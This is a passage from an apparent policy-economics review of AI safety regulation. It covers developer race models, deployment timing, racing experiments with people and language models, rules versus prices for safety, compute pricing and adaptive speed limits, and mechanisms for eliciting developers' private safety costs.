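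Gan's own variations show how much the result depends on its assumptions. Removing the contest before the other distortion closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that figure falls to 69 percent, and averaging over both orders of removal gives 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour. The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate of its size comes from a single scenario.

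Two of the comparisons bear on what a planner should control. Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, with no limit on research, lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent. When one lab adopts the cautious pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. UChicago Harris expects more from such commitments, reporting that competitors should slow down too if the commitment is convincing. The disagreement is mostly about how much rivals slow, which Gan warns depends on how the prize is divided. A lab that shares Gan's view would make its own slowdown conditional on everyone else's, as Anthropic's filing describes.

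### Launching first, or letting a rival go first

Racing can also distort when firms launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between deploying a possibly unsafe technology now and testing it privately first. Deployment shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it is not. The first firm to deploy keeps a larger market share.

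If private tests are accurate, firms learn nothing from an early launch that they couldn't learn more safely by testing. Both may still launch early to avoid being second. This is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger or the firms' technologies are more similar. Similarity matters because a firm gains most from going first when its rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise it has no rival to be ahead of. If one firm's product is safe, a rival product built on similar technology tends to be safe too.

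When firms' products are similar and their private tests are poor, a rival's launch becomes the best available test of a firm's own product, and the rival's customers bear the risk. Each firm may then wait for the other, even where both would earn more if both launched. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from rushing to launch, to waiting too long, to a point where none would launch early in any case. A developer that holds back a release may therefore be free riding on a competitor's launch rather than being careful.

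Choi and colleagues also qualify the previous section's idea that full liability would correct a developer's incentives. A firm's launch decision matches what is best for society only if the law makes the firm bear the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If customers gain twice as much from a product as its maker earns in profit, the maker should bear one third of the harm. A maker that bore all the harm would launch too late. This rule works for a single firm or for firms acting together, but competing firms can still rush, so Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating deployment directly.

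### What each model takes as known

| Model | What each firm decides | What the model treats as known or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to split resources between speed and safety | Resources are scarce, and what goes to speed cannot go to safety |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Its speed at every moment | Both firms' capabilities are public; safety advances at a set rate whatever the firms spend |
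| *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | The disaster risk at each level of technology, and at first each firm's decision to stop |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | The share of compute for capability research | Safety effort is fixed, and all labs use the same technology |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether to deploy now or test first | The odds that a technology is unsafe, and how similar the two firms' risks are |

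No developer in these models appears to have a safety cost that it alone knows. Fudenberg and Koh relax the assumption that capabilities are public and find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. They also cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on firms that are unsure of each other's capabilities. In both cases, the private information is about capabilities rather than safety costs.

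If developers' costs are private, restraint would probably be harder to sustain. Pacing works because each firm can recognise a rival's defection and respond to it. But a developer that sees a rival spend little on safety, without knowing the rival's costs, cannot tell whether the rival is trying to take the lead or finds safety expensive, so it might retaliate against a competitor that was doing its best.

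### Races in the laboratory

Little direct evidence shows how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

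Only players who won or tied risked losing everything for choosing Unsafe. The probability of that loss was the fraction of rounds they played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 units.

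From the second round on, the 340 people who finished chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The data did not support the researchers' advance predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, or that their general taste for risk would affect their choices.

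The finding in the title came from a post hoc analysis and is weaker than it sounds. When both players had just chosen Safe, being behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but this result reaches conventional significance only if the analysis also includes each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates associate being behind with slightly less Unsafe play.

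Imitation has better support. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. When the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the association is about half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han do not present it as causal.

The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people unsafe, because every player faced a rival under the same rules. No one outside the race could be hurt, and safety had the same known cost for every player. The experiment does suggest that threatening the winner with a bigger private loss may improve safety less than one would hope when a small lead wins the whole prize.

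In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time. Individual people varied widely, whereas each model mostly kept to a narrow pattern. Claude Opus 5, for example, almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

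These figures describe how the models play and are very weak evidence about how AI companies behave. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on one small model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that they worked out the state of the race. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races do not properly test the claim that fragmentation raises risk.

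### Merging the developers into one project

If much of the problem comes from developers falling behind their rivals, the most direct remedy is to merge them into a single project. This would be the fullest form of central allocation, since one body would control the entire budget for speed and safety. The race models support this. In the sketch above, going from three firms to two cuts the chance of doom from 55 to 28 percent, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. A merged developer would also take into account harm to all the firms that formed it, and those firms would no longer have a competitive reason to withhold safety techniques from each other.

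Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) is the fullest discussion of merging Western AGI projects, and it tentatively opposes the idea. It grants that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies but questions by how much, since teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible.

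If Western developers merged, they would still be racing China. Pooling compute might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the critical moment. But China might centralise in response, and pausing a project meant to beat China might be politically difficult. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would also be a more tempting target. Forethought doesn't think anyone can say how these effects balance.

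Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses its uncertainty. The deciding factor is the power a single project would hold. Such a project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial pressure to share its best systems. Its charter could include checks and balances, but a project can abandon its own policies more easily than it can escape competition. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize control permanently. This risk seems to belong in the comparison, but none of the race models includes it.

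A merger would not solve the information problem either. Engineers would still know better than the project's directors what a safeguard costs, and they would still be competing for a share of the budget. An outside planner would be worse placed, because it could no longer compare one developer's account of a safeguard with another's.

Labs can gain the benefits of ending the race without merging. In Gan's model, either a common limit on research or immediate publication of every capability finding would produce the slower pace while the labs stay separate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see promise in a cautious public project that enters alongside the private firms. The argument for merging is therefore strongest where a common rule would fail because nobody could verify that separate companies were obeying it.

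## Setting a rule or a price without knowing costs

Without asking developers about their private costs, a planner can require the same amount of safety from each of them, or it can offer a price for each unit of safety and let them decide how much to supply.

### One level for everyone

Under a uniform rule, the planner in the running example sets the same x for every developer, knowing only that θ averages 2. The average net benefit is 12x − x², which peaks at x = 6. At that level, the net benefit is 54 for the low-cost developer and 18 for the high-cost developer, for an average of 36. The full-information optimum is 48. The uniform rule falls short by 12 because the low-cost developer should produce twice as much and the high-cost developer a third less.

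Independent choice, by contrast, divides the work correctly but produces too little of it, for an average of 48(2β − β²). That exceeds 36 exactly when the captured share β is above ½.

The threshold falls when costs differ more. Suppose θ is either 0.5 or 3.5. Its mean is still 2, so the best uniform rule is still 6 units and still yields 36. But the optimum rises to about 82, because a developer with such low costs should produce 24 units. Independent choice takes advantage of this and the rule does not, so independent choice now does better whenever β is above ¼. In general, if R is the fraction of the optimum that the best uniform rule achieves, independent choice does better when

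β > 1 − √(1 − R).

A planner therefore needs some idea of how widely costs vary, even if it can't tell which developers have high costs. The little evidence available suggests a modest spread. In the cases from Gan described earlier, the delay from moving compute out of capability research varies by less than 40 percent. This is weak evidence because it covers only one component of cost in one hypothetical scenario. If the spread were modest, with θ at 1.6 for one developer and 2.4 for the other, the rule would achieve 96 percent of the optimum, and independent choice would do better only if β were above 0.8.

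Racing also strengthens the case for the uniform rule. With the racing loss of 3 per unit described earlier, independent choice does better than the rule only if β is above ¾. The rule's outcome is unaffected by racing because no developer gets ahead under it.

Laws usually set a minimum rather than an exact level, and a low minimum works well only when some developers would exceed it anyway. With β at ½, the low-cost developer produces 6 units without any rule, so the planner can choose the minimum to suit the high-cost developer. A minimum of 4 raises that developer from 2 units to 4 and leaves the other at 6. The average is 39, better than either a rule of 6 or no rule. If β were only ¼, the low-cost developer would also stop at 4, and the average would be 32.

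### Paying for each unit

Suppose the planner pays each developer a subsidy of 12(1 − β) per unit, which is the part of the benefit that the developer doesn't capture. Every developer then receives 12 for each unit and stops where the next one costs 12, at x = 12/θ. The average net benefit is the full 48, even though developers report nothing and the planner doesn't know anyone's θ.

With β at ½, the subsidy is 6 per unit. The planner pays the low-cost developer 72 and the high-cost one 24, an average of 48 per developer. These payments are transfers, so they don't reduce net benefit directly. But if raising the money through taxes costs society an extra 25 percent, the average net benefit falls from 48 to 36, no better than with no subsidy. If the planner halves the subsidy to 3, the developers produce 9 and 3 units, and the average net benefit after the cost of raising the money is 40.5.

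The planner could avoid the bill by paying only for units above a standard and charging for units below it. With a standard of 8 units and a rate of 6 per unit, the low-cost developer receives 24, the high-cost developer pays 24, and both still produce the optimal amounts. The high-cost developer is 30 worse off than if left alone. A government could impose this scheme, but a voluntary consortium would probably lose that member.

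The planner still has to know β, though a wrong estimate does fairly little harm. If it sets the subsidy for a β of ½ and the true figure is ¼ or ¾, the average is 45 instead of 48. With the racing loss of 3 per unit, the subsidy has to rise to 9, which raises the average payment to 72.

Counting the units is a much bigger problem. Paying per unit of safety avoids the need to know costs only if the planner can measure safety, and nobody can. A planner could instead reimburse part of what developers spend. When β is ½, covering half of all costs also leads each developer to the optimal amount of safety, and it costs the planner only 24 on average. But the planner then has to trust the spending that developers report, and each developer has an incentive to describe capability research as safety work.

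### When a rule beats a price

In the running example, a price always works better than a rule because each unit of safety is worth 12, however many units there are. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out what happens when the value of a unit depends on how many there are. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) gives a compact version of his result, which applies here with only the letters changed.

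Let q be the amount of safety, and let q₀ be the amount at which the value of the next unit equals its expected cost, m. The next unit actually costs

m + u + c(q − q₀)

and is worth

m − b(q − q₀).

The cost shock u has mean zero and variance σ². The developer knows u, but the planner does not. The slope c measures how quickly the cost of a further unit rises, and the slope b measures how quickly its value falls.

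A planner that fixes the quantity chooses q₀. A planner that fixes the price chooses m, and the developer responds by producing q₀ − u/c, so it does less when costs are high and more when they are low. If every unit were worth m, this flexibility would gain u²/(2c). But if the value of a unit falls as the quantity rises, swings in quantity do harm, because the units lost in expensive times are worth more than the units gained in cheap ones. That costs bu²/(2c²). Averaging over u gives the advantage of the price over the quantity:

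Δ = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

Suppose c is 2 and u is equally likely to be +4 or −4. The price is better by 4 when b is 0, the two are equally good when b is 2, and the fixed quantity is better by 8 when b is 6. Greater uncertainty about costs widens any gap between the two instruments but does not change which is better. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, observes that a price stabilises the cost of the last unit and lets the quantity vary, while a quantity rule does the reverse.

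Weitzman's shock raises the cost of every unit by the same amount. In the running example, θ multiplies the cost, so the developers' costs are close together for the first units and far apart later, and the formula is only an approximation. Applied around 6 units, it puts the advantage of a price at 9, but the true figure is 12. The formula still gives the correct dividing line between a price and a rule. If the value of a unit is 12 at 6 units and falls at rate b as the developer's own output rises, the best price beats the best rule until b reaches 2, the average θ.

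The value of safety may fall very steeply near a danger threshold. Suppose a developer that produces fewer than 7 units causes a disaster so costly that the planner must rule it out. Requiring 7 units from every developer yields 35 on average. To get 7 units from the high-cost developer with a single price, the planner has to make each unit worth 21 to that developer, including the benefit it already captures. At the same price, the low-cost developer produces 21 units, well past the point where more is worthwhile, so the price yields only 21 on average.

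A price also does badly if the developers with high costs are the ones whose safety matters most, because it gets the least safety from them. Suppose a unit of safety is worth 18 at the high-cost developer and 6 at the low-cost one, so that the average is still 12. Both should now produce exactly 6 units, so a uniform rule happens to be ideal.

| Situation | Best uniform rule | Best single price | Full-information optimum |
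|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth 12 | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Disaster below 7 units | 35 | 21 | 41.25 |
| Units worth 18 at the high-cost developer, 6 at the other | 36 | 27 | 36 |

Uncertainty about benefits drops out of Weitzman's formula only if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. Pizer and Prest note that nobody in the literature they review has shown such a relationship to matter in practice. AI could well be an exception, because a more capable model may be both more dangerous and harder to make safe. This is a conjecture, but it should make a planner hesitate before relying on a price alone.

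### Prices that vary and duties that developers trade

If harm rises steeply with emissions, that is a reason to avoid a single fixed price, but a regulator can still use a price that varies with emissions. Pizer and Prest describe a 2002 proposal by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell in which the regulator sets the price after firms report their total emissions, based on its estimate of the harm from further emissions. The price is high when emissions are dangerously high and lower otherwise. This improves on both a fixed price and a fixed quantity, and firms report only their emissions, not the cost of reducing them. Pizer and Prest object that nobody had seen such a policy in practice.

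A simpler version combines a price with a minimum. Weitzman notes that such combinations can never do worse than a pure price or a pure quantity, since each of those is a special case. In the disaster example, a minimum of 7 units plus a total reward of 12 per unit leads the low-cost developer to produce 12 units and the high-cost developer 7. The average is 41.25, the best even a fully informed planner could do. The planner only has to know where the danger threshold is, but that may be hard to know for AI.

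A planner could instead set a total and let developers trade, as governments do with pollution permits. Suppose two developers must each supply 6 units, but either can pay the other to supply some of its share. If one has low costs and the other high, the low-cost developer will supply 9 units and the high-cost developer 3. If the two developers' costs are independent, the average net benefit across all combinations of costs is 40.5 per developer, compared with 36 without trading.

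That gain depends on overall safety being the sum of the developers' units. In a weakest-link situation, the same trade reduces overall safety from 6 to 3, because the extra units at the low-cost developer add no protection. One-for-one trading also fails when each developer poses a separate risk, since a unit can be worth much more at a dangerous developer than at a safe one. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quantities can beat tradable ones whenever the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes, even if the exchange rates reflect expected benefits. Weakest-link safety is an extreme case of complements, goods that are each worth more when there is more of the other, and trading is never the best instrument for complements.

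Developers might also want to shift safety work between years, doing less this year in return for more next year. Weitzman finds that, if the regulator cannot revise its policy, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than allowing such shifts. Pizer and Prest view them more favourably when the regulator revises its policy as it learns. Firms that can save permits base their current decisions on the rules they expect later, so a well-meaning regulator can correct current behaviour by announcing future quantities.

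Their own example also shows how this goes wrong. When the United States began debating tighter limits on sulphur dioxide in 2004, the price of existing permits moved with expectations, years before any new limit could apply. From 2006, regulators reconsidered the rule and the courts struck it down, and the permit price eventually fell to zero. A tax would at least have stayed in place until someone changed it. AI developers also can't save all their safety work for later. Some research findings will protect future models, but careful testing of this year's model can't make up for failing to test next year's.

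### Which instrument suits AI

Nobody has measured how quickly the costs and benefits of AI safety rise or fall, so the formula can't determine whether a rule or a price is better. It still gives a reason to treat some harms differently from others. For everyday errors, such as a customer-service agent giving wrong answers, each further reduction is probably worth about as much as the last, and a price or liability rule lets the developers with the lowest costs make the largest reductions. For safeguards against help with biological weapons, protection that falls just short of stopping a determined novice may be worth very little, so a required minimum seems better, even though it will cost some developers far more than others.

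Developers also answer to several governments. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that even when other jurisdictions act strategically, a jurisdiction regulating pollution should still use the original formula, with its own costs and benefits, to choose between a price and a quantity limit. The result assumes that uncertainty in one jurisdiction is independent of uncertainty in another. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI because the same few companies operate in many countries, so an unexpected change in the cost of a safeguard would affect all of those countries.

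### Pricing compute instead of safety

A planner that can't set a price on safety can still influence the price of chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a developer's odds of winning a race but can also make its system harder to keep safe.

Three numbers describe the technology. A 1 percent increase in safety compute raises safety by g percent, and a 1 percent increase in performance compute raises performance by h percent. A 1 percent increase in performance lowers safety by d percent. When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely exactly when

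d > g/h.

To see why, suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power g − dh. With g and h both at ½ and d at 2, the factor is about 0.71, so buying more of both makes the developer less safe, and making compute more expensive improves safety. With d at ½, the factor is about 1.19, and making compute more expensive reduces safety. Whether to raise the price of compute therefore depends on whether safety work keeps up as models improve, which is one of the main disputes in AI safety.

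Giving one developer cheaper compute has less predictable effects. A large enough discount can make disaster as unlikely as the planner likes, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. A smaller discount may only intensify the race. Even a discount for the more cautious developer often lowers safety if that developer is only slightly more cautious than its rivals.

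The reason is clearest when one developer is more cautious because it expects a disaster to harm it more. If it gets the discount, its less cautious rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer's extra safety spending may not make up for this. If the less cautious developer gets the discount instead, it has less reason to cut safety, so the cautious one sacrifices less safety in response. When caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, favouring the cautious developer reliably works best only if its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

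These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are not theorems. They also assume full information, meaning that the planner and all the developers know how productive each developer is and what it believes. A planner that had to rely on developers' own reports would struggle to tell slightly cautious developers from very cautious ones, and the advice depends on that difference.

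### When the planner does not know the danger either

So far the planner has known what safety is worth but not what it costs. With frontier AI, the planner may also not know how dangerous the technology is, and the developer may know more about that too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for rules that work tolerably well even then. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can't reverse the decision. The firm learns whether the technology is harmful partly by scaling up and partly by waiting. The regulator learns no more than the firm does, and perhaps much less. The firm tends to scale up too fast because it bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gain.

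The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would choose to scale the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. It updates the limit as it learns more. There is no tax below the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however biased it is. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path, and the limit produces that path. If the firm knows more and chooses to stay below the limit, it must have found a reason for caution. Since the firm is less cautious than the regulator, society should welcome the delay.

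When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the regulator would also never later want to replace the speed limit with a better rule, and no other rule with this guarantee has that property. The speed limit therefore works without the regulator committing to keep it, unlike the arrangements that pay developers for information.

A tax can perform much worse than a hard limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that under a tax proportional to development, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. This can happen when a technology's harms are rare and extreme. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm becomes just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. A hard limit prevents this continued development, which a small tax would not deter.

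This result differs from the running example, where a subsidy of 6 per unit was perfect, because here the planner doesn't know the value of safety. A price works when the planner knows that value and the developer knows the cost, because the price makes the developer take into account a value it would otherwise ignore. Without knowing the value, the planner has no sound basis for setting the price. However, a rule that is best in the worst case may do poorly on average. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't cover how to divide safety work among several.

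### Fixing the risk or fixing the date

A planner may also be unsure how much protection safety research will provide. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats this as the central unknown in the AI Futures Project scenario described earlier. Low research productivity has much the same role there as a high θ in the running example.

The paper draws a comparison with Weitzman. A ceiling on monthly risk fixes the danger but lets the schedule slip if research goes badly, while fixed minimum compute shares keep the schedule and let the danger vary. In the scenario, the planner can delay for 12 months before a rival catches up. The ceiling causes 25 months of delay if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum compute shares keep the delay to 12 months however productive research is. But if safety research achieves nothing, they raise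 the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating each dangerous model without learning how to control it.

Whether a planner can promise both the ceiling and the deadline depends on productivity. To meet the ceiling, the final model's danger would have to fall by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. If productivity is as assumed and all compute goes to safety, each halving takes about 3 months, so the work takes 17.2 of the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed level, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

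One plan does keep them if productivity is at least 0.69 of that level. The developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the normal development path. By then its compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it is enough for capability research at the original pace, and the rest can go to safety. At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. More generally, a planner can make a promise without knowing productivity exactly, but it needs good evidence that productivity isn't below some minimum.

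Gan's paper on the allocation of compute tests a simpler commitment, in which the planner chooses a constant division of compute before it knows how safety research works. The 13 possible technologies differ in how productive the research is and whether its findings carry over to stronger models, among other things. The planner picks the shares that minimise its largest regret. Regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best choice it could have made from the same options with full knowledge.

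Not knowing costs makes little difference in most cases. In the ten technologies where safety work does not also advance capabilities, the fixed shares come within 0.28 percentage points of the informed choice at every budget tested. A given division of compute costs customers the same amount in all ten, so the planner knows in advance which divisions fit the budget, and the best of these barely changes from one technology to another.

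The regret is much larger when safety work also advances capabilities, because this overlap lowers the net cost of safety work and an informed planner would ask for more of it. In the main case, the largest regret is 5.9 points. Learning whether the overlap exists would eliminate that regret, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The planner may therefore want to start by asking each developer how much of its safety work it would have done anyway.

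A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the fixed shares in the main case leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and an informed choice from the same options would barely reduce that chance. Gan's model has only one lab, so it also leaves out the loss from giving the same rule to developers with different costs.

### When a weak minimum lowers safety

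A minimum can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The developer sets an initial level of safety, the specialist can raise it, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

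If revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it evenly, each adds 0.25 without regulation, so the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, which is less than the product already reaches. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 whatever happens. If the developer adds nothing, it receives 0.2 in revenue at no cost, compared with a profit of 0.1875 before. So it stops investing, the specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

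By Laufer and colleagues' formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect when revenue is split evenly. They prove that some weak minimum backfires in every version of this model in which both companies receive part of the revenue. The effect resembles Tsoy's finding, described earlier, that customers cut their own safety training when their provider does more, but with the roles reversed.

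Setting minimums for both companies can avoid the problem and leave both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law makes that possible. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, much as firms in a race may want common limits.

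The two companies in this model are supplier and customer, and each knows the other's costs. The developer can cut its investment to nothing because it can calculate that the specialist will still find it worthwhile to comply. If the specialist's costs were private, the developer would risk losing the sale, since a specialist with high costs might abandon the product. Private information might therefore make this kind of backfiring less common, although Laufer and colleagues do not examine that case. It would also make the regulator's job harder, because whether a minimum of 0.4 is weak depends on what the companies would have done without it, which depends on their costs.

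## Why developers misreport costs and what a planner can learn without paying

If a planner asks developers for their costs, each developer's answer will depend on how the planner intends to use it.

### What a report buys

Developers that pay for their own safety work have a reason to overstate its cost, since a higher reported cost brings a lighter assignment. Regulators face the same problem with pollution. Firms might tell the truth if they had no idea how the regulator would use their answers, but Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, think it more likely that firms would exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution.

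If the planner uses the reports to set a charge, developers understate their costs instead. Suppose the planner wants 6 units of safety from each developer and charges for each missing unit. With a captured share β of ½, a low-cost developer (θ = 1) produces 6 units without any charge, while a high-cost developer (θ = 3) needs a charge of 12 per missing unit to do the same. A high-cost developer that claims low costs pays nothing and keeps producing 2 units.

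When developers share a budget, the direction of the lie depends on what the planner is trying to achieve. Suppose a low-cost and a high-cost developer share 12 units of compute for safety work. Producing x units of safety takes θx²/2 units of compute, so k units of compute produce

√(2k/θ)

units of safety. A planner that wants the most safety in total gives 9 units of compute to the low-cost developer and 3 to the high-cost one. In a weakest-link situation, the planner wants to raise the lower of the two safety levels, so it gives 3 to the low-cost developer and 9 to the high-cost one.

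| Compute for low-cost / high-cost developer | Safety at low-cost developer | Safety at high-cost developer | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 3 | 4.24 | 1.41 | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| 6 / 6 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 5.46 | 2.00 |
| 3 / 9 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.90 | 2.45 |

Each developer wants as much of the compute as it can get. Even compute restricted to safety work is welcome, because it frees chips the developer would otherwise have used for that work. Gan notes that outsiders can detect compute more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.

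If the planner is maximising the total, a developer that claims low costs gets 9 units instead of 6 when the other claims high costs, and 6 instead of 3 when the other claims low costs. If the planner is protecting the weakest link, a developer gets 3 extra units by claiming high costs, whatever the other claims. Either way, both developers make the same claim, so the planner gives them 6 units each. The equal split loses about 3 percent of the total in the first case and 18 percent of the lower safety level in the second.

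An equal split can therefore fairly be called near-optimal when developers' safety contributions add up, but not when the weakest developer decides the outcome. Research on other scarce resources finds the same incentive to exaggerate. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) notes that reports "carry virtually no information" when there is one resource to share and no money changes hands. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) studies how to distribute supplies fairly when recipients may overstate their needs, as in disaster relief. Ignoring this possibility can cause substantial losses, particularly when supplies are neither plentiful nor very scarce.

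A different formula for dividing the compute wouldn't help. If some report always brought a developer more compute, the developer would make that report regardless of its costs, so its share can't depend on its own report. With two developers and a fixed total, each gets whatever the other doesn't, so neither share can depend on either report.

*Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022) finds an exception to this when two departments compete for a fixed budget. Asking them can help if one department's information also bears on the other's expected returns. For example, suppose two developers each run one of two tests, and each test is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the results match, the first developer's project should get the money, and if they differ, the second's should. Neither developer can improve its chances by lying about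 its own result, as long as the other tells the truth. A planner can't use this method to learn a cost parameter that concerns only one developer.

A planner can learn more without paying if it has two different things to allocate. For example, if it can offer both compute and time with government weapons experts, it could require a developer that wants a better chance of getting one to accept a worse chance of getting the other. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that probabilities can replace money in this way, although the lotteries needed to elicit the information also make the allocation less efficient.

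### When the planner believes the reports

In the running example, suppose developers pay for the safety they are assigned, β is ½, and the planner believes their reports. The planner then assigns 12 units to a developer that reports low costs and 4 to one that reports high costs, as in the full-information optimum.

A low-cost developer that reports truthfully receives 72 in benefits and spends 72, so it gains nothing. If it claims high costs, it receives 24 and spends 8, for a gain of 16. A high-cost developer reports truthfully, because 12 units would cost it 216. Both types therefore report high costs, and the planner assigns everyone 4 units. The average net benefit is 32, less than the 36 the planner would get by applying the uniform rule without asking about costs.

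A larger captured share, β, makes honesty more attractive. The low-cost developer gains 144β − 72 by telling the truth and 48β − 8 by lying, so telling the truth is its best reply only when β is at least ⅔. At exactly ⅔, it would most like to produce 8 units, halfway between the two assignments.

That threshold depends on there being only two possible reports. If developers could report any cost, each would exaggerate its true cost θ by a factor of 1/β, so with β at ½ it would report double. The planner would then assign it 12 divided by the reported cost, or 12β/θ, which is what the developer would have chosen on its own.

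### A menu without payments

The planner can do better if it stops assigning the ideal amount for each reported cost. Suppose it offers every developer a choice between 3 units and 9 units, and commits itself to accepting whichever the developer picks. With β at ½, each developer's own gain is:

| Developer | Gain from choosing 3 units | Gain from choosing 9 units |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost (θ = 1) | 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 | 54 − 40.5 = 13.5 |
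| High-cost (θ = 3) | 18 − 13.5 = 4.5 | 54 − 121.5 = −67.5 |

The high-cost developer chooses 3. The low-cost developer is indifferent, and the planner can get it to choose the larger option by asking for just under 9. The net benefit is 67.5 from the low-cost developer and 22.5 from the high-cost one, an average of 45. The planner pays nothing, and the average is within 3 of the full-information optimum.

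The menu works because it leaves out 6 units, the amount the low-cost developer prefers. The developer has to choose between 9 units and 3, which it dislikes equally. The planner also asks the high-cost developer for 3 units rather than the ideal 4, which makes the smaller option less tempting to the low-cost developer.

A low-cost developer prefers the uniform rule, which gives it a gain of 18, to the menu, which gives it 13.5. The high-cost developer much prefers the menu because the uniform rule leaves it with a loss of 18. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) shows that consulting an informed party can benefit the decision maker and harm that party if their interests differ enough. Developers may therefore resist being asked about their costs even when the planner does not intend to deceive them.

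How much a menu achieves depends on β. To keep a low-cost developer from choosing the smaller option, the average of the two options can't exceed 12β. The best pair is 6β and 18β, which yields an average net benefit of

144β − 108β²

for β between ⅓ and ⅔. Above ⅔, the planner can offer the ideal amounts, 4 and 12. Below ⅓, no menu does better than requiring 6 units from everyone, because options small enough to make the low-cost developer choose honestly would produce too little safety.

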